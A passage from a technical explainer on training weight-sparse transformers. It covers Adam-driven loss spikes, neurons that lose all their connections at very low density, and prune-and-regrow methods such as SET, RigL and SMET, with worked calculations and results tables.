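As a model learns, the gradients of some weights shrink, and $v_t$ shrinks with them, so Adam's effective steps grow until they break the condition. The gradients then start to rise, but with a $\beta_2$ close to 1, $v_t$ consists almost entirely of old gradients. It therefore keeps falling for a while, the steps keep growing and the loss rises sharply. Eventually the gradients become large enough to raise $v_t$, which shortens the steps, and training recovers.

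Bai and colleagues showed this first on the loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$, which has the same curvature everywhere. With a $\beta_2$ of 0.99, training became unstable at step 782, but $v_t$ didn't start to rise until step 845. With a $\beta_1$ of 0.6 and a $\beta_2$ of 0.5, $v_t$ reacted at once, and the loss only oscillated slightly. They then trained a transformer with about 10 million parameters and a $\beta_2$ of 0.999, and its loss spiked seven times. Before each spike, the second moments of the embedding and value matrices were multiplied by about 0.999 at each step, as they would be if the new gradients contributed nothing. In a transformer with 187 million parameters, lowering $\beta_2$ consistently made spikes less frequent.

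They also found that steep curvature alone is a poor predictor. In a small network trained with Adam, the curvature in the steepest direction crossed the threshold ten times, but only seven spikes followed. Each occurred when the curvature along the gradient itself,

$$
\frac{g_t^\top\hat H_t\,g_t}{\|g_t\|^2},
$$

also exceeded $2/\gamma$, where $\hat H_t$ is the matrix in parentheses in the stability condition. For the transformer, they required it to stay above the threshold for three steps in a row, to filter out noise between batches, and this matched all seven spikes. A program can compute the quantity without building the full matrix, but it becomes expensive for models well beyond 200 million parameters.

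Gao and colleagues' settings guard against this mechanism in two ways. A $\beta_2$ of 0.95 makes $v_t$ respond quickly. If the gradients suddenly become and stay ten times larger, the steps peak at about $1.1\,\gamma$, compared with $5.2\,\gamma$ for a $\beta_2$ of 0.999 (calculated without $\epsilon$). The large $\epsilon$ limits how far the effective steps can grow. However small $v_t$ becomes, the stability condition holds as long as the curvature of the loss stays below $38\,\epsilon/\gamma$. At a learning rate of 0.05, this limit is 76 with an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, but less than 0.00001 with the default. In one of Bai and colleagues' small networks, raising $\epsilon$ to 0.1 at the start of a spike eliminated it.

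A spike in a run with these settings therefore probably has another cause. A developer who goes back to the default $\epsilon$ and $\beta_2$ loses both protections.

### Other causes in a sparse run

The rising learning rate is an obvious possible cause of instability. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) examined checkpoints from dense models with 43 to 787 million parameters, trained with AdamW, using local simulations of training at different multiples of the actual learning rate. At many checkpoints, training stayed bounded just below the actual rate and exploded just above it. This depended on the schedule, the peak rate and the batch size, and it didn't happen with the smallest batches or at extreme peak rates. If sparse models also train this close to the limit, tripling the rate in the last hundredth of the annealing period could easily make training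 explode.

Changes to the mask can raise the loss even when the optimizer is stable. To check, a developer can compute the loss on the same batch just before and just after the projection. If most of the increase comes from the projection, lowering $\beta_2$ won't help. The flip rate that Hu and colleagues use, divided here by the density, shows whether many connections are changing at once. It also helps to log the share of each matrix's sum of squares that the projection removes, since replacing many tiny weights may do less harm than removing a few large ones. In prune-and-regrow methods, newly added connections can also cause instability.

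Another possibility is that a few weights have very large gradients. A sparse neuron may depend on only two inputs, so a single weight can carry an entire signal. Clipping by the overall root-mean-square is insensitive to this. In the example model, a single gradient entry would have to reach about 20,000 to trigger clipping. If the masked weights had zero gradients, the active weights' gradients would still need a root-mean-square of 32. Logging the largest gradient in each matrix reveals the problem, and clipping each matrix separately is a natural remedy, though Gao and colleagues don't report testing it.

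Very small embeddings can have a similar effect. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* explains that they produce large gradients in the early layers because normalisation scales the embeddings up. In its dense models, applying weight decay to the embeddings raised the "spike score", a measure of how often a run spikes, from 0.092 to 0.16. Weight decay acts quickly at Gao and colleagues' learning rates. By calculation, a weight with no gradient loses half its value in about 140 steps at a learning rate of 0.05 with PyTorch's form of decay. Exempting the embeddings from weight decay wouldn't favour them over other matrices in the projection, because each matrix has its own threshold.

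The table matches these signs to remedies based on the mechanisms above. Researchers have tested most of these mechanisms only in dense models, so the remedies are starting points for a sparse run.

| What the logs show | Likely cause | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| The loss jumps at the projection, mostly near the end of annealing | The mask is changing too fast | A cubic anneal or a longer one |
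| A matrix's gradients shrink, then grow while its $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is still falling | Stale second moments | A lower $\beta_2$ or a larger $\epsilon$ |
| Spikes begin in the first few percent of training | Learning rate too high for the dense phase | A longer warm-up |
| Spikes begin as the learning rate peaks and disappear when it is halved | Learning rate too high for the sparse phase | A lower peak |
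| The largest gradient in one matrix jumps, but the overall root-mean-square doesn't | A few weights with large gradients | Clipping each matrix separately |
| The spike disappears when training restarts from a checkpoint with different data | An unusual batch | Skipping that batch |

Several of these causes can occur together, especially at the end of a linear anneal, when the mask changes fastest and the learning rate peaks. The easiest way to separate them is to restart from a checkpoint saved shortly before the spike and change one thing at a time. Holding the density constant for a few hundred steps while the learning rate follows its schedule tests whether the changing mask caused the spike. The learning rate can be tested the same way, by holding it constant while the density follows its schedule.

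Some loss spikes need no remedy. Bai and colleagues distinguish neutral, benign, malignant and catastrophic spikes, but say that telling them apart reliably remains an open problem. In a sparse run, the loss can return to its earlier level even though many connections have changed, so the masks from before and after a spike are worth comparing as well as the losses.

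## Preventing neurons from losing all their connections

An MLP neuron reads from the residual stream through one set of weights and writes to it through another. When a projection keeps only 1 weight in 1,000, it can easily remove every weight in one or both of a neuron's sets. A neuron is dead if it no longer affects the model's output and receives no gradient that could revive it. Connections can also be dead, such as a nonzero weight that leads into a neuron with no outputs and takes up part of the budget without affecting any prediction.

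### The gradients of one neuron

For one token, let $x$ be the vector the neuron reads, $u$ its incoming weights, $b$ its bias and $v$ its outgoing weights. The neuron computes $a=\phi(u\cdot x+b)$ and adds $a\,v$ to the MLP's output. The activation function $\phi$ is GELU, which is zero at zero and has a slope of ½ there. If $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the MLP's output, then

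$$
\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial v}=a\,\delta,\qquad
\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial u}=\phi'(u\cdot x+b)\,(v\cdot\delta)\,x .
$$

The outgoing weights therefore get a gradient only if the activation is nonzero, and the incoming weights only if at least one outgoing weight is nonzero. For a neuron without a bias, this gives four cases:

| Nonzero weights left | Activation | Gradient of incoming weights | Gradient of outgoing weights |
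|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming and outgoing | Varies | Nonzero | Nonzero |
| Outgoing only | 0 | $\tfrac12(v\cdot\delta)\,x$ | 0 |
| Incoming only | Varies | 0 | $a\,\delta$ |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A neuron that has lost only its incoming or only its outgoing weights still gets a gradient on the missing weights, so they can return. If it has lost both, it gets no gradient, as with the earlier pair of zero weights in series. Computing dense gradients doesn't help, because all 4,096 of the neuron's gradients are zero. Once AdamW's averages of past gradients have faded, nothing moves the weights away from zero.

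A neuron that has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing weights also has limited time to recover. The weights on the remaining side receive no gradient from the loss, so weight decay shrinks them by half in about 140 steps at a learning rate of 0.05. To reconnect the neuron, a weight on the missing side has to exceed the projection's threshold in a single update. If the remaining side falls below its own threshold first, the neuron is dead.

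A nonzero bias would keep the activation away from zero, so the outgoing weights would still get a gradient. But biases are sparse too, and at a density of 1 in 1,000, only about 8 of a layer's 8,192 neurons have a nonzero bias.

The activation sparsity in Gao and colleagues' models probably makes losing inputs more serious than it appears in the table. A neuron with no inputs and no bias always has an activation of exactly zero, so it is never in the quarter that AbsTopK keeps, as long as at least a quarter of the layer's activations are nonzero. If the program passes gradients only through the kept activations, as is usual, the neuron's incoming weights also get no gradient, so losing its inputs alone kills it. This follows from the architecture, but Gao and colleagues don't discuss it.

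Attention channels can die in a similar way. A query channel affects the attention scores only through its product with the matching key channel, so each gets a gradient only if the other is nonzero. If both lose all their inputs, neither can recover.

### How many neurons random placement would disconnect

If the surviving weights were distributed at random, about 13 percent of neurons ($0.999^{2048}$) would have no incoming weights at a width of 2,048 and a density of 0.001. The next table also covers other densities and neurons with no outgoing weights.

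| Density | Average incoming weights | No incoming weights | No incoming or no outgoing weights | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.5 | Almost never | Almost never | Almost never |
| 0.2% | 4.1 | 1.7% | 3.3% | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 2.05 | 13% | 24% | 1.7% |
| 0.05% | 1.02 | 36% | 59% | 13% |

At a density of 0.1 percent, about 1,975 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer would lack inputs or outputs, including 136 that would lack both. About 13 percent of the weights into neurons would have no effect, because they would lead to neurons without outputs.

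These numbers are a benchmark rather than a prediction, since training doesn't place weights at random. Gradients can repair a neuron that has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing weights, which makes such one-sided neurons rarer. But strong outgoing weights give the incoming weights larger gradients, and vice versa, so neurons that are weak on one side tend to be weak on the other. Real masks may therefore have fewer one-sided neurons than the benchmark and more neurons with no connections at all.

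The residual stream's channels are much less likely to lose all their connections. In the example model with eight layers, a calculated average of about 84 weights write to each channel, counting the embedding and every attention and MLP block.

### The floor of four connections

To reduce the chance of dead neurons, the projection lets each neuron and attention channel keep at least four nonzero weights. A program can do this by keeping the four largest entries for each neuron even if they fall below the matrix's threshold. The rule has to apply from the dense phase onwards, because once all of a neuron's entries are exactly zero, keeping the four largest doesn't restore any connections.

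Gao and colleagues report that the rule worsens the loss and has an unclear effect on interpretability, and they aren't sure they would use it again. They also suspect that it keeps alive some irrelevant neurons that would otherwise have died, which could make a random sample of the model's nodes look less interpretable.

Even so, their training leaves many dead neurons. They don't say how many, or why the floor fails to prevent them. One possible reason is that the weights it preserves can be too small to have an effect. If a neuron's four incoming weights are tiny, its activation is rarely among the largest quarter, so those weights rarely get a gradient and weight decay shrinks them further. The neuron then does nothing, although its weights are still nonzero and count towards L0.

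The floor also doesn't fit the sparsest models as described. At a density of 1 in 1,000, an MLP matrix in the example model may keep 16,777 weights, but four for each of its 8,192 neurons would take 32,768. A floor of four in every matrix needs a density of at least 4 in 2,048, or about 1 in 500. There are several ways this could have worked:

- The floor may override the budget. The attention and MLP matrices would then have about twice their stated density, and the whole model would have 795,000 nonzero weights instead of 411,000.
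- The four may include incoming and outgoing weights together. This would just fit, but it would leave only 786 of the 33,554 weights in a layer's MLP for the projection to place freely. A neuron could also have four inputs and no outputs.
- The sparsest models may be wider. At a width of 4,096, the average would be 4.1, so nearly every neuron would sit at the floor.
- Those runs may have used a lower floor or none. Gao and colleagues caution that their description doesn't apply exactly to every model.

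(The numbers in the list are calculated.)

The documentation for the released models doesn't settle the question. OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, the guide to the published code, names the models used for the main scaling results by size, L0 and activation sparsity, but has a placeholder instead of the exact training hyperparameters. It also lists two models used for the hand-analysed circuits, with 118 million and 475 million total parameters. The smaller one is older and was trained by a somewhat different method, with several L0 values at once.

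The available figures suggest that at least one released model is dense enough to meet the floor. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) studied a model with a sparsity of about 99 percent. *CSP-Atlas* (Wilam, 2026) gives a width of 2,048 for the model OpenAI published on Hugging Face. If these are the same model, its neurons have about 20 nonzero incoming weights on average. One neuron that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined has nine. The circuits also suggest that nodes have more than two connections per side. In the quote-closing circuit, two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges, about ten each, and 59 other nodes in the bracket-counting model have 1,217, about 21 each.

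Other weight-sparse transformers stay further from the limit. The three sparse models in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* average about 16, 15 and 8 incoming weights per neuron, calculated from their widths and densities. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses models 2,048 channels wide but removes at most 90 percent of the weights, which leaves about 205 per neuron. Success at these densities is weak evidence that neurons would survive at 1 in 1,000. Anyone training at that density should decide whether the floor or the budget takes priority, and log the number of nonzero weights after applying both rules.

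### Reinitialisation, slower annealing and wider exploration

Gao and colleagues hope that better reinitialisation, which means finding dead neurons during training and giving them new weights, will fix the problem, but they report no experiment with it. Researchers already do this for sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) treats a feature as dead if it was never active over the period counted. For each dead feature, the algorithm picks a random input and computes the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. It points the feature's outgoing weights in that direction, sets the incoming weights to a tenth of the same vector, and resets the bias to zero. The revived feature then responds to something the other features had missed.

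*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* tests a version of this in language models with sparse activations. In these models, a neuron dies when its gate is negative for every input, because the activation function then outputs zero. After every training step, the program shrinks the gate weights of dead neurons and adds random noise to them. This almost eliminated dead neurons without noticeably slowing training. Introducing the sparsity penalty on a schedule worked about as well, since most neurons had died very early. But the dead neurons still had dense weights, so reviving them didn't require choosing which connections to restore.

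In a weight-sparse model, the next projection also sets a restored connection back to zero unless its value exceeds the threshold or the program exempts it for a while. At a fixed budget, keeping it displaces another connection. A cautious approach would restore only the incoming weights. While the outgoing weights are still zero, the neuron adds nothing to the stream, so the restoration barely disturbs the model. The outgoing weights then get the gradient $a\,\delta$, which shows where the neuron's output would reduce the loss, but only if the new activation is large enough to pass AbsTopK. If it passes, it may push another neuron out of the largest quarter. The new incoming weights also need protection until an outgoing weight has returned. There seems to be no published test of this scheme on weight-sparse transformers.

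Slower annealing gives a neuron more time to replace lost connections while it still has some left. Gao and colleagues extended annealing for their largest and sparsest models because it helped. The replication got a slightly lower loss with an exponential schedule (called geometric earlier). Neither reports how many neurons died, so a lower death rate is only one possible explanation for these improvements.

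Training for longer after a neuron has died is much less promising. *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* (2026) trained small networks on two sets of synthetic images for 100 more epochs after they had reached their target sparsity. The share of dead neurons went from 34.4 to 34.7 percent on one set and from 62.7 to 59.8 percent on the other. These networks were not transformers, but the result fits the gradient formulas, which imply that a fully disconnected neuron cannot recover however long training lasts.

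Exploring a wider range of masks helps only if the method doesn't rely on gradients alone. A method that adds the connections with the largest gradients will never reconnect a fully disconnected neuron, because the gradients for that neuron's connections are zero. Adding some connections at random would reach it, and a single incoming weight could be enough to give its outgoing connections nonzero gradients. Gao and colleagues suggest better exploration as a possible improvement but don't test whether it would reduce the number of dead neurons.

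The floor is the only one of these remedies with a reported ablation aimed at dead neurons in weight-sparse transformers, and it made the loss worse.

### Counting dead neurons

The quickest way to count disconnected neurons uses only the mask. A program counts each neuron's nonzero incoming and outgoing weights and checks whether it has a bias. It can then remove neurons that have no outputs, or that have neither inputs nor a bias, and repeat the count for the parts connected to them. This finds chains of dead connections that a single pass would miss. But if training enforces a minimum number of connections per neuron, the count may be zero even when many neurons do nothing.

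A second check is to run the model on a large sample of text and record which neurons are ever nonzero after AbsTopK. The check should also record how much each activation varies, since a neuron with a constant activation acts only as a bias. Results should also state what counts as a neuron, because Wilam uses the word for the 2,048 channels of an MLP's output, not for the 8,192 neurons inside the MLP.

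Inactivity doesn't show whether a neuron can recover, so the program also has to check gradients, including those of masked weights. *Aurora* (2026), a paper on an optimizer for dense models, defines dead components as those with persistently small gradients and updates. To test finished models, it freezes the weights and averages gradients over 1,000 steps. The paper warns that this makes it hard to distinguish dead neurons from those that have learned a stable feature, whose gradients may also average to almost zero.

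Squared gradients avoid most of this confusion because they can't cancel. AdamW's second moment already averages them, but with $\beta_2=0.95$ it mostly covers the last 20 or so batches, so a neuron that responds to rare text could look dead for a while. Summing the squares over a longer period, across all the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, is a safer test, and gives exactly zero for a fully disconnected neuron.

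Dead neurons should also be counted separately for each layer, because an average over the whole model would hide differences between layers. *Aurora* reports that in the open-weight model Rnj-1, a large share of the neurons in early layers were dead, but beyond layer ten the share was consistently below 0.1 percent. Neurons that were dead on one dataset were almost always dead on the others, so the choice of text seems to matter little, at least in those dense models.

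Finally, a neuron can be active and get gradients but contribute almost nothing. One can detect this by fixing its activation at its average and measuring the change in loss. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim make a similar measurement for single weights by setting each to zero. They treat changes in loss below about $10^{-6}$ as noise, and a very small measured effect isn't evidence that a connection does anything.

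### Usable width

A model's total parameter count includes every position in its matrices, including those of dead neurons. If 24 percent of the MLP neurons in the example model were unusable, about 65 million of its 411 million weight positions would be unusable too, but dense hardware would still multiply them all. The remaining neurons would also have to share all the nonzero weights, which would raise their average from 2.05 to 2.7 incoming weights. The model is made wide to give each neuron fewer connections, and this increase works against that.

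The gap grows as the model gets wider. Suppose a developer doubles the example model's width but keeps the same number of nonzero weights in each MLP matrix. Each matrix then has four times as many entries and each MLP layer has twice as many neurons, but a neuron has only about one incoming and one outgoing nonzero weight on average. If the nonzero weights are placed at random, the number of neurons with at least one of each would rise from about 6,220 to 6,730 per layer, or 8 percent (again by calculation).

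Gao and colleagues found that wider models with the same L0 had both lower loss and smaller circuits, so training evidently uses the extra width better than random placement of the nonzero weights would. They attribute the gain partly to the larger choice of positions, since specifying which of the $N$ weights are nonzero takes roughly $L_0\log N$ bits. That number falls only slightly if a quarter of the neurons are dead, which may be why widening still helps. Reporting the number of live neurons in each layer alongside total parameters and L0 would show how much of the added width a model uses.

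## Pruning and regrowing connections at constant density

Prune-and-regrow training, also called dynamic sparse training, has no dense phase, unlike an annealed run. It starts from a random mask at the target density and trains only the active weights. At regular intervals, it prunes the active weights with the smallest magnitudes and activates the same number of masked weights, so the density stays constant.

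### SET and RigL

The two best-known versions differ mainly in how they choose new connections. Sparse evolutionary training (SET), which Mocanu, Mocanu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Scalable training of artificial neural networks with adaptive sparse connectivity*, picks them at random. RigL picks the masked positions where the gradient of the loss is largest. In a common framework, the two look like this:

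```
choose a random mask with density d for every matrix
for each training step t:
    if t is a multiple of ΔT and t < T_end:
        for each matrix:
            k = f(t) × number of active weights
            drop the k active weights with the smallest magnitude
            SET:   activate k masked positions at random
            RigL:  compute the gradient for every position and
                   activate the k masked positions where it is largest
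            set the new weights to 0
    else:
        update the active weights with the optimizer
```

Mocanu and colleagues replaced 30 percent of the connections after every pass through the training data. *Rigging the Lottery* lowers the fraction over time:

$$
f(t)=\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T_{\text{end}}}\right).
$$

With $\alpha=0.3$, an update near the start replaces 30 percent of the active weights, one halfway to $T_{\text{end}}$ replaces 15 percent, and the last few replace almost none. Updates occur every $\Delta T=100$ steps by default. They stop after about three quarters of the run, which gave slightly better results than continuing to the end.

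A new weight starts at zero, so activating it doesn't change the model's output. In the RigL experiments, starting from random values or from small steps along the gradient did no better. A new weight that has hardly grown by the next pruning step is among the smallest, so it is likely to be dropped again.

### One RigL update by hand

Take a matrix with eight positions, four of them active. Dots mark the masked positions, and all the numbers are invented:

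$$
W=\begin{pmatrix}0.60&\cdot&-0.05&\cdot\\ \cdot&-0.40&\cdot&0.10\end{pmatrix},\qquad
g=\begin{pmatrix}0.02&-0.30&0.05&0.01\\0.08&-0.03&0.20&0.04\end{pmatrix}.
$$

If the replacement fraction is one half, $k=2$. RigL drops −0.05 and 0.10, the two smallest active weights. Among the six positions now open, the gradients −0.30 and 0.20 are the largest in magnitude, so it activates those two:

$$
W'=\begin{pmatrix}0.60&0&\cdot&\cdot\\ \cdot&-0.40&0&\cdot\end{pmatrix}.
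$$

SET would choose two of the six at random and would have a 1 in 15 chance of picking the same pair.

Suppose the gradients stay constant for the next 100 steps of plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01. The new weights grow to 0.30 and −0.20, much larger in magnitude than the two they replaced. Under the same conditions, Gao and colleagues' projection would have reset both to zero after every step, because single updates of 0.003 and 0.002 are too small to displace a weight of 0.05. Prune-and-regrow gives each new connection 100 steps to grow, but it can test only a few at a time.

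### The original experiments

Mocanu and colleagues trained a network of fully connected layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The dense version had 20.3 million weights and reached 68.7 percent accuracy. With 279,000 weights, or 1.4 percent as many, a fixed random mask reached 62.2 percent and SET reached 74.8 percent. SET's gain over the fixed mask is more informative than its gain over the dense network, because dense networks of this kind overfit easily. Accuracy also depended heavily on which weights were dropped. Choosing them at random sharply reduced accuracy, and choosing the largest ones reduced it to chance.

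*Rigging the Lottery* compared the methods on ResNet-50, the image classifier described earlier. The dense network reached 76.8 percent accuracy on ImageNet.

| Method | 80% sparse | 90% sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed random mask | 70.6% | 65.8% |
| SET | 72.9% | 69.6% |
| RigL | 74.6% | 72.0% |
| Gradual magnitude pruning | 75.6% | 73.9% |
| RigL, five times as many steps | 76.6% | 75.7% |

RigL outperformed pruning from a dense start only in a longer training run. That could be a disadvantage for interpretable models, because Gao and colleagues found that training on more tokens generally made circuits larger.

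A further experiment shows why changing the mask helps. The researchers trained a network with a fixed mask and looked for a low-loss path from its weights to a better, pruned solution. They found no such path using only the connections in the two sparse networks, but found one when they allowed all connections. Training the fixed-mask network further with RigL also improved it, while training it further with the same mask did not.

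The early results on language were weaker. On a small recurrent network that predicted text one character at a time, RigL did better than the other sparse methods but not as well as pruning. Lee and colleagues later compared the methods on T5-Base with 80 percent of its weights removed. The losses per token were:

| Method | Loss |
|---|---|
| Dense | 2.57 |
| Hidden dense copy with a top-$k$ mask | 2.71 |
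| Gradual magnitude pruning | 2.98 |
| RigL | 3.10 |
| SET | 3.13 |
| Fixed random mask | 3.21 |

The top-$k$ run lowered its density on the cubic schedule and gave every masked weight a gradient at every step. It closed most of the gap between a fixed mask and the dense model, while RigL closed about a sixth of it.

### In-time over-parameterization

Dense training has an advantage even if most of the weights end up at zero, because it can consider every possible connection. *Do We Actually Need Dense Over-Parameterization?* (2021), by Liu, Yin and colleagues, argues that a sparse model can gain the same advantage over time. At any one step it has few weights, but as the mask changes it tries many different ones. The paper calls this in-time over-parameterization. What matters on this account is the share of all positions that have been active at least once:

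$$
R=\frac{1}{N}\left|\,\bigcup_{t} \{\,j : z_{t,j}=1\,\}\right| ,
$$

where $z_{t,j}$ is the mask entry for weight $j$ at step $t$.

For random regrowth, $R$ is easy to estimate. If each update replaces a fraction $r$ of the active weights, a masked position has a chance of about $rd/(1-d)$ of being chosen, so after $n$ updates

$$
R\approx 1-(1-d)\left(1-\frac{rd}{1-d}\right)^{n}.
$$

The next table applies this formula to runs that replace 20 percent of the active weights every 100 steps.

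| Density | Positions tried in 20,000 steps | Steps needed to try 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Practically all | 2,900 |
| 10% | 99% | 9,800 |
| 1% | 34% | 113,000 |
| 0.1% | 4% | 1.15 million |

A method may therefore work well at a density of 10 percent because it has time to try nearly every position. At a density of 1 in 1,000, the same settings would leave 96 percent of the positions untested. Even a tested position gets only one trial, and the connections it depends on may be missing at the time.

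### Loss spikes after regrowth

Until recently, most research on prune-and-regrow used image classifiers. *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied SET and RigL to language models similar to Meta's LLaMA and found that the loss jumped after every mask update. The jumps were larger when the model was larger, when each update replaced more weights, and when updates were further apart.

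To find the cause, they changed one part of the procedure at a time. Dropping weights without adding new ones caused no spikes. Adding new ones but giving them the optimizer history they would normally lack greatly reduced the spikes or removed them. They call the problem a cold start. A new weight's two Adam moments begin at zero. Adam's bias correction is meant to compensate for this, but it depends on the global step count, so late in training it no longer does anything. The first step of a new weight is then

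$$
\gamma\,\frac{1-\beta_1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2}},
$$

which is $3.16\,\gamma$ for their settings, $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.999$. The steps of established weights are usually smaller than $\gamma$, because their gradients keep changing sign. The first step isn't even the largest. If the gradient stays constant, the steps of a new weight peak at about $6.6\,\gamma$ some 12 steps after regrowth (by calculation).

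Their method, Sparse Memory-Efficient Training (SMET), makes three changes to the optimizer:

- Each new weight gets its own step count, so that bias correction works again and its first step is at most $\gamma$.
- The learning rate of a new weight rises from zero to its full value over 10 steps.
- The learning rate for the whole run is the dense model's rate divided by $\sqrt d$.

SMET regrows connections at random, replacing 20 percent of the active weights every 100 steps. The embedding and output matrices stay dense. In the largest models, which have about 1 billion parameters and trained on 13.1 billion tokens, SMET reached a perplexity of 15.61, compared with 15.56 for the dense model. At 60 million parameters, its perplexity was lower than the dense model's, at 33.38 compared with 34.06. Xiao and colleagues don't give the density for this comparison. The published sizes imply that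 more than half of the smallest model's parameters are in the matrices that stay dense, so that result is weak evidence about sparse training.

The tests with stated densities used a model with 350 million parameters, trained for 20,000 steps on 2.6 billion tokens. The table gives perplexities.

| Method | Density 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random mask | 22.90 | 23.55 | 25.40 | 27.44 |
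| SET | 24.71 | 26.38 | 27.87 | 28.96 |
| SET with warm-up for new weights | 22.52 | 24.08 | 25.59 | 27.67 |
| SMET | 21.61 | 22.93 | 23.93 | 25.85 |
| RigL | 25.75 | 27.83 | 28.85 | 29.90 |
| SMET with RigL's regrowth rule | 22.52 | 24.01 | 24.78 | 26.50 |

Without the new optimizer rules, changing the mask gave worse results than keeping it fixed. Warm-up removed most of the damage, but it only brought SET to about the level of a fixed mask. SMET still beat the fixed mask, though with a higher learning rate than the fixed-mask runs apparently used. Sparse models generally need higher learning rates, so the fixed mask might have improved with one too. The experiments show that SMET repairs the instability, but not how much the changing mask adds.

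Random regrowth also did better than gradient-based regrowth at every density. Xiao and colleagues chose it for simplicity and don't explain why it did better. Gradient-based regrowth may do worse because many of the connections it adds are redundant. A weight's gradient is the product of its input and the gradient at its output, summed over tokens, so the weights with the largest gradients tend to share a few inputs or outputs.

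The cold start should matter much less with Gao and colleagues' optimizer settings. With their $\beta_2$ of 0.95, a new weight's first step is only $0.45\,\gamma$, and under a constant gradient its steps peak at $1.1\,\gamma$. Their $\epsilon$ of 0.1 shrinks the steps further when gradients are small. Prune-and-regrow probably doesn't need the warm-up with these settings, but it does with a $\beta_2$ of 0.999.

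### Two rules for the learning rate

SMET's factor of $1/\sqrt d$ grows with sparsity as Gao and colleagues' $1/\sqrt{L_0}$ does. Wu and colleagues, whose team overlaps with SMET's, instead multiply the dense learning rate by $1/d$, the same density factor as in SµPar. At a density of 0.1, SMET's factor is 3.2 and Wu and colleagues' is 10. At 0.001, they are 32 and 1,000.

Wu and colleagues based their rule on a model with 1.92 billion parameters. The best learning rate they list is $2^{-11}$ for the dense model, $2^{-9}$ at a density of 0.25 and $2^{-8}$ at 0.125. But they tried only three closely spaced rates at each of the two lower densities. The square-root rule would give $2^{-10}$ and $2^{-9.5}$, both outside the ranges they searched. The results therefore support a rate well above the dense one, but a lower rate than those they tried might have done as well. At a density of 1 in 1,000,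 a developer should search the whole range between the two rules.

### Sparse models trained on repeated data

Wu and colleagues tested whether sparsity helps when there is too little text to train on without repetition. They trained LLaMA-style models with 15 million to 960 million active weights on 520 million to 2.6 billion distinct tokens, for up to 16 passes. They used SET because RigL performed similarly but took nearly twice the compute.

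Repeating text is worth less than adding new text. Their formula expresses this as an effective amount of data,

$$
D'=U+U R^{*}\left(1-e^{-R_d/R^{*}}\right),
$$

where $U$ is the number of distinct tokens and $R_d$ is the number of passes after the first. A larger $R^*$ means that repetition stays useful for longer. It rose from 4.4 in dense models to about 6.9 at 50 percent sparsity. By calculation, 16 passes are then worth about 7.1 passes' worth of new text, compared with 5.3 for a dense model.

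Under the fitted law, loss is lowest at 45 to 50 percent sparsity when the supply of text is fixed and compute is unlimited. To match the best dense model with the least arithmetic, the best sparsity is 60 to 75 percent, which reduces training arithmetic by a factor of 8 to 10. This factor includes only operations on nonzero weights. On hardware that also multiplies the zeros, an eightfold reduction at 60 percent sparsity shrinks to about threefold.

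These optima are a poor guide to models built for interpretability, which use far higher sparsity to get small circuits. In a more relevant experiment, Wu and colleagues kept the number of active weights fixed while increasing the total. The loss fell at first, then levelled off or rose slightly, which they attribute to a shortage of text for the larger model. When the number of active weights was small enough, the loss kept falling up to the highest sparsity they tried. The example model has 411,000 nonzero weights, far fewer than the 15 million in their smallest setting, so their findings are compatible with Gao and colleagues' gains from widening a model.

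### At 1 active weight in 1,000

The lowest density Wu and colleagues tested is 6.25 percent, and Xiao and colleagues went no lower than 10 percent. Both are far above 0.1 percent, and several difficulties grow as density falls.

The first is the extra computation that RigL's dense gradients require. *Rigging the Lottery* notes that this work stays in proportion to the density only if the interval between updates satisfies $\Delta T>1/d$, which means more than 1,000 steps at this density. With the usual 100 steps, the dense gradients would more than quadruple the arithmetic of an ideal sparse program (by calculation). Longer intervals can worsen results, however. Xiao and colleagues tried intervals from 50 to 300 steps and got the best results at 100, although ResNet-50 still did fairly well at 1,000 in the original RigL experiments.

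RigL also ranks the masked positions by the gradient of a single batch, which is noisy. Suppose that each update replaces 20 percent of the active weights and that the noise is normally distributed with the same standard deviation at every position. At a density of 0.25, a masked weight needs a gradient of about 1.8 standard deviations of the noise to be selected. At 0.001, it needs about 3.7, because there are so many candidates for the available places that noise alone produces enough gradients of that size to fill them all. Averaging gradients over several batches would help. In *Leave it to the Specialist*, Xiao, Ansell and colleagues (2025) similarly accumulate gradients over time to make training more stable when they regrow connections in already pruned language models.

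Starting new weights at zero also prevents fully disconnected neurons from recovering. Only random regrowth, as in SET, can reconnect these neurons. But if a neuron's new incoming weight starts at zero, the neuron still outputs nothing and its outgoing weights still get no gradient, so the new weight doesn't grow and the next update is likely to drop it. The experiments that found no benefit from random starting values used much denser networks, where neurons rarely lose all their connections.

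A random initial mask makes this worse because, as calculated earlier, about a quarter of MLP neurons would start training with no inputs or no outputs. An annealed run reaches the same density with connections that have already been useful.

The evidence closest to this density also favours a dense start. Lee and colleagues trained a small network to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man with 2 percent of its weights. Gradual magnitude pruning scored 2,124 points on average, SET 1,723, RigL 1,535 and a fixed mask 1,157, though scores varied widely between runs. Randrianantenaina and colleagues compared ways of pruning LLaMA-2-7B to 1 percent density and found that regrowth did not make up for a bad starting mask. Cutting the model in one step and then letting connections regrow during fine-tuning gave a perplexity of 92 or 160, depending on how they made the cut, compared with the 46.1 mentioned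 earlier for gradual pruning without regrowth.

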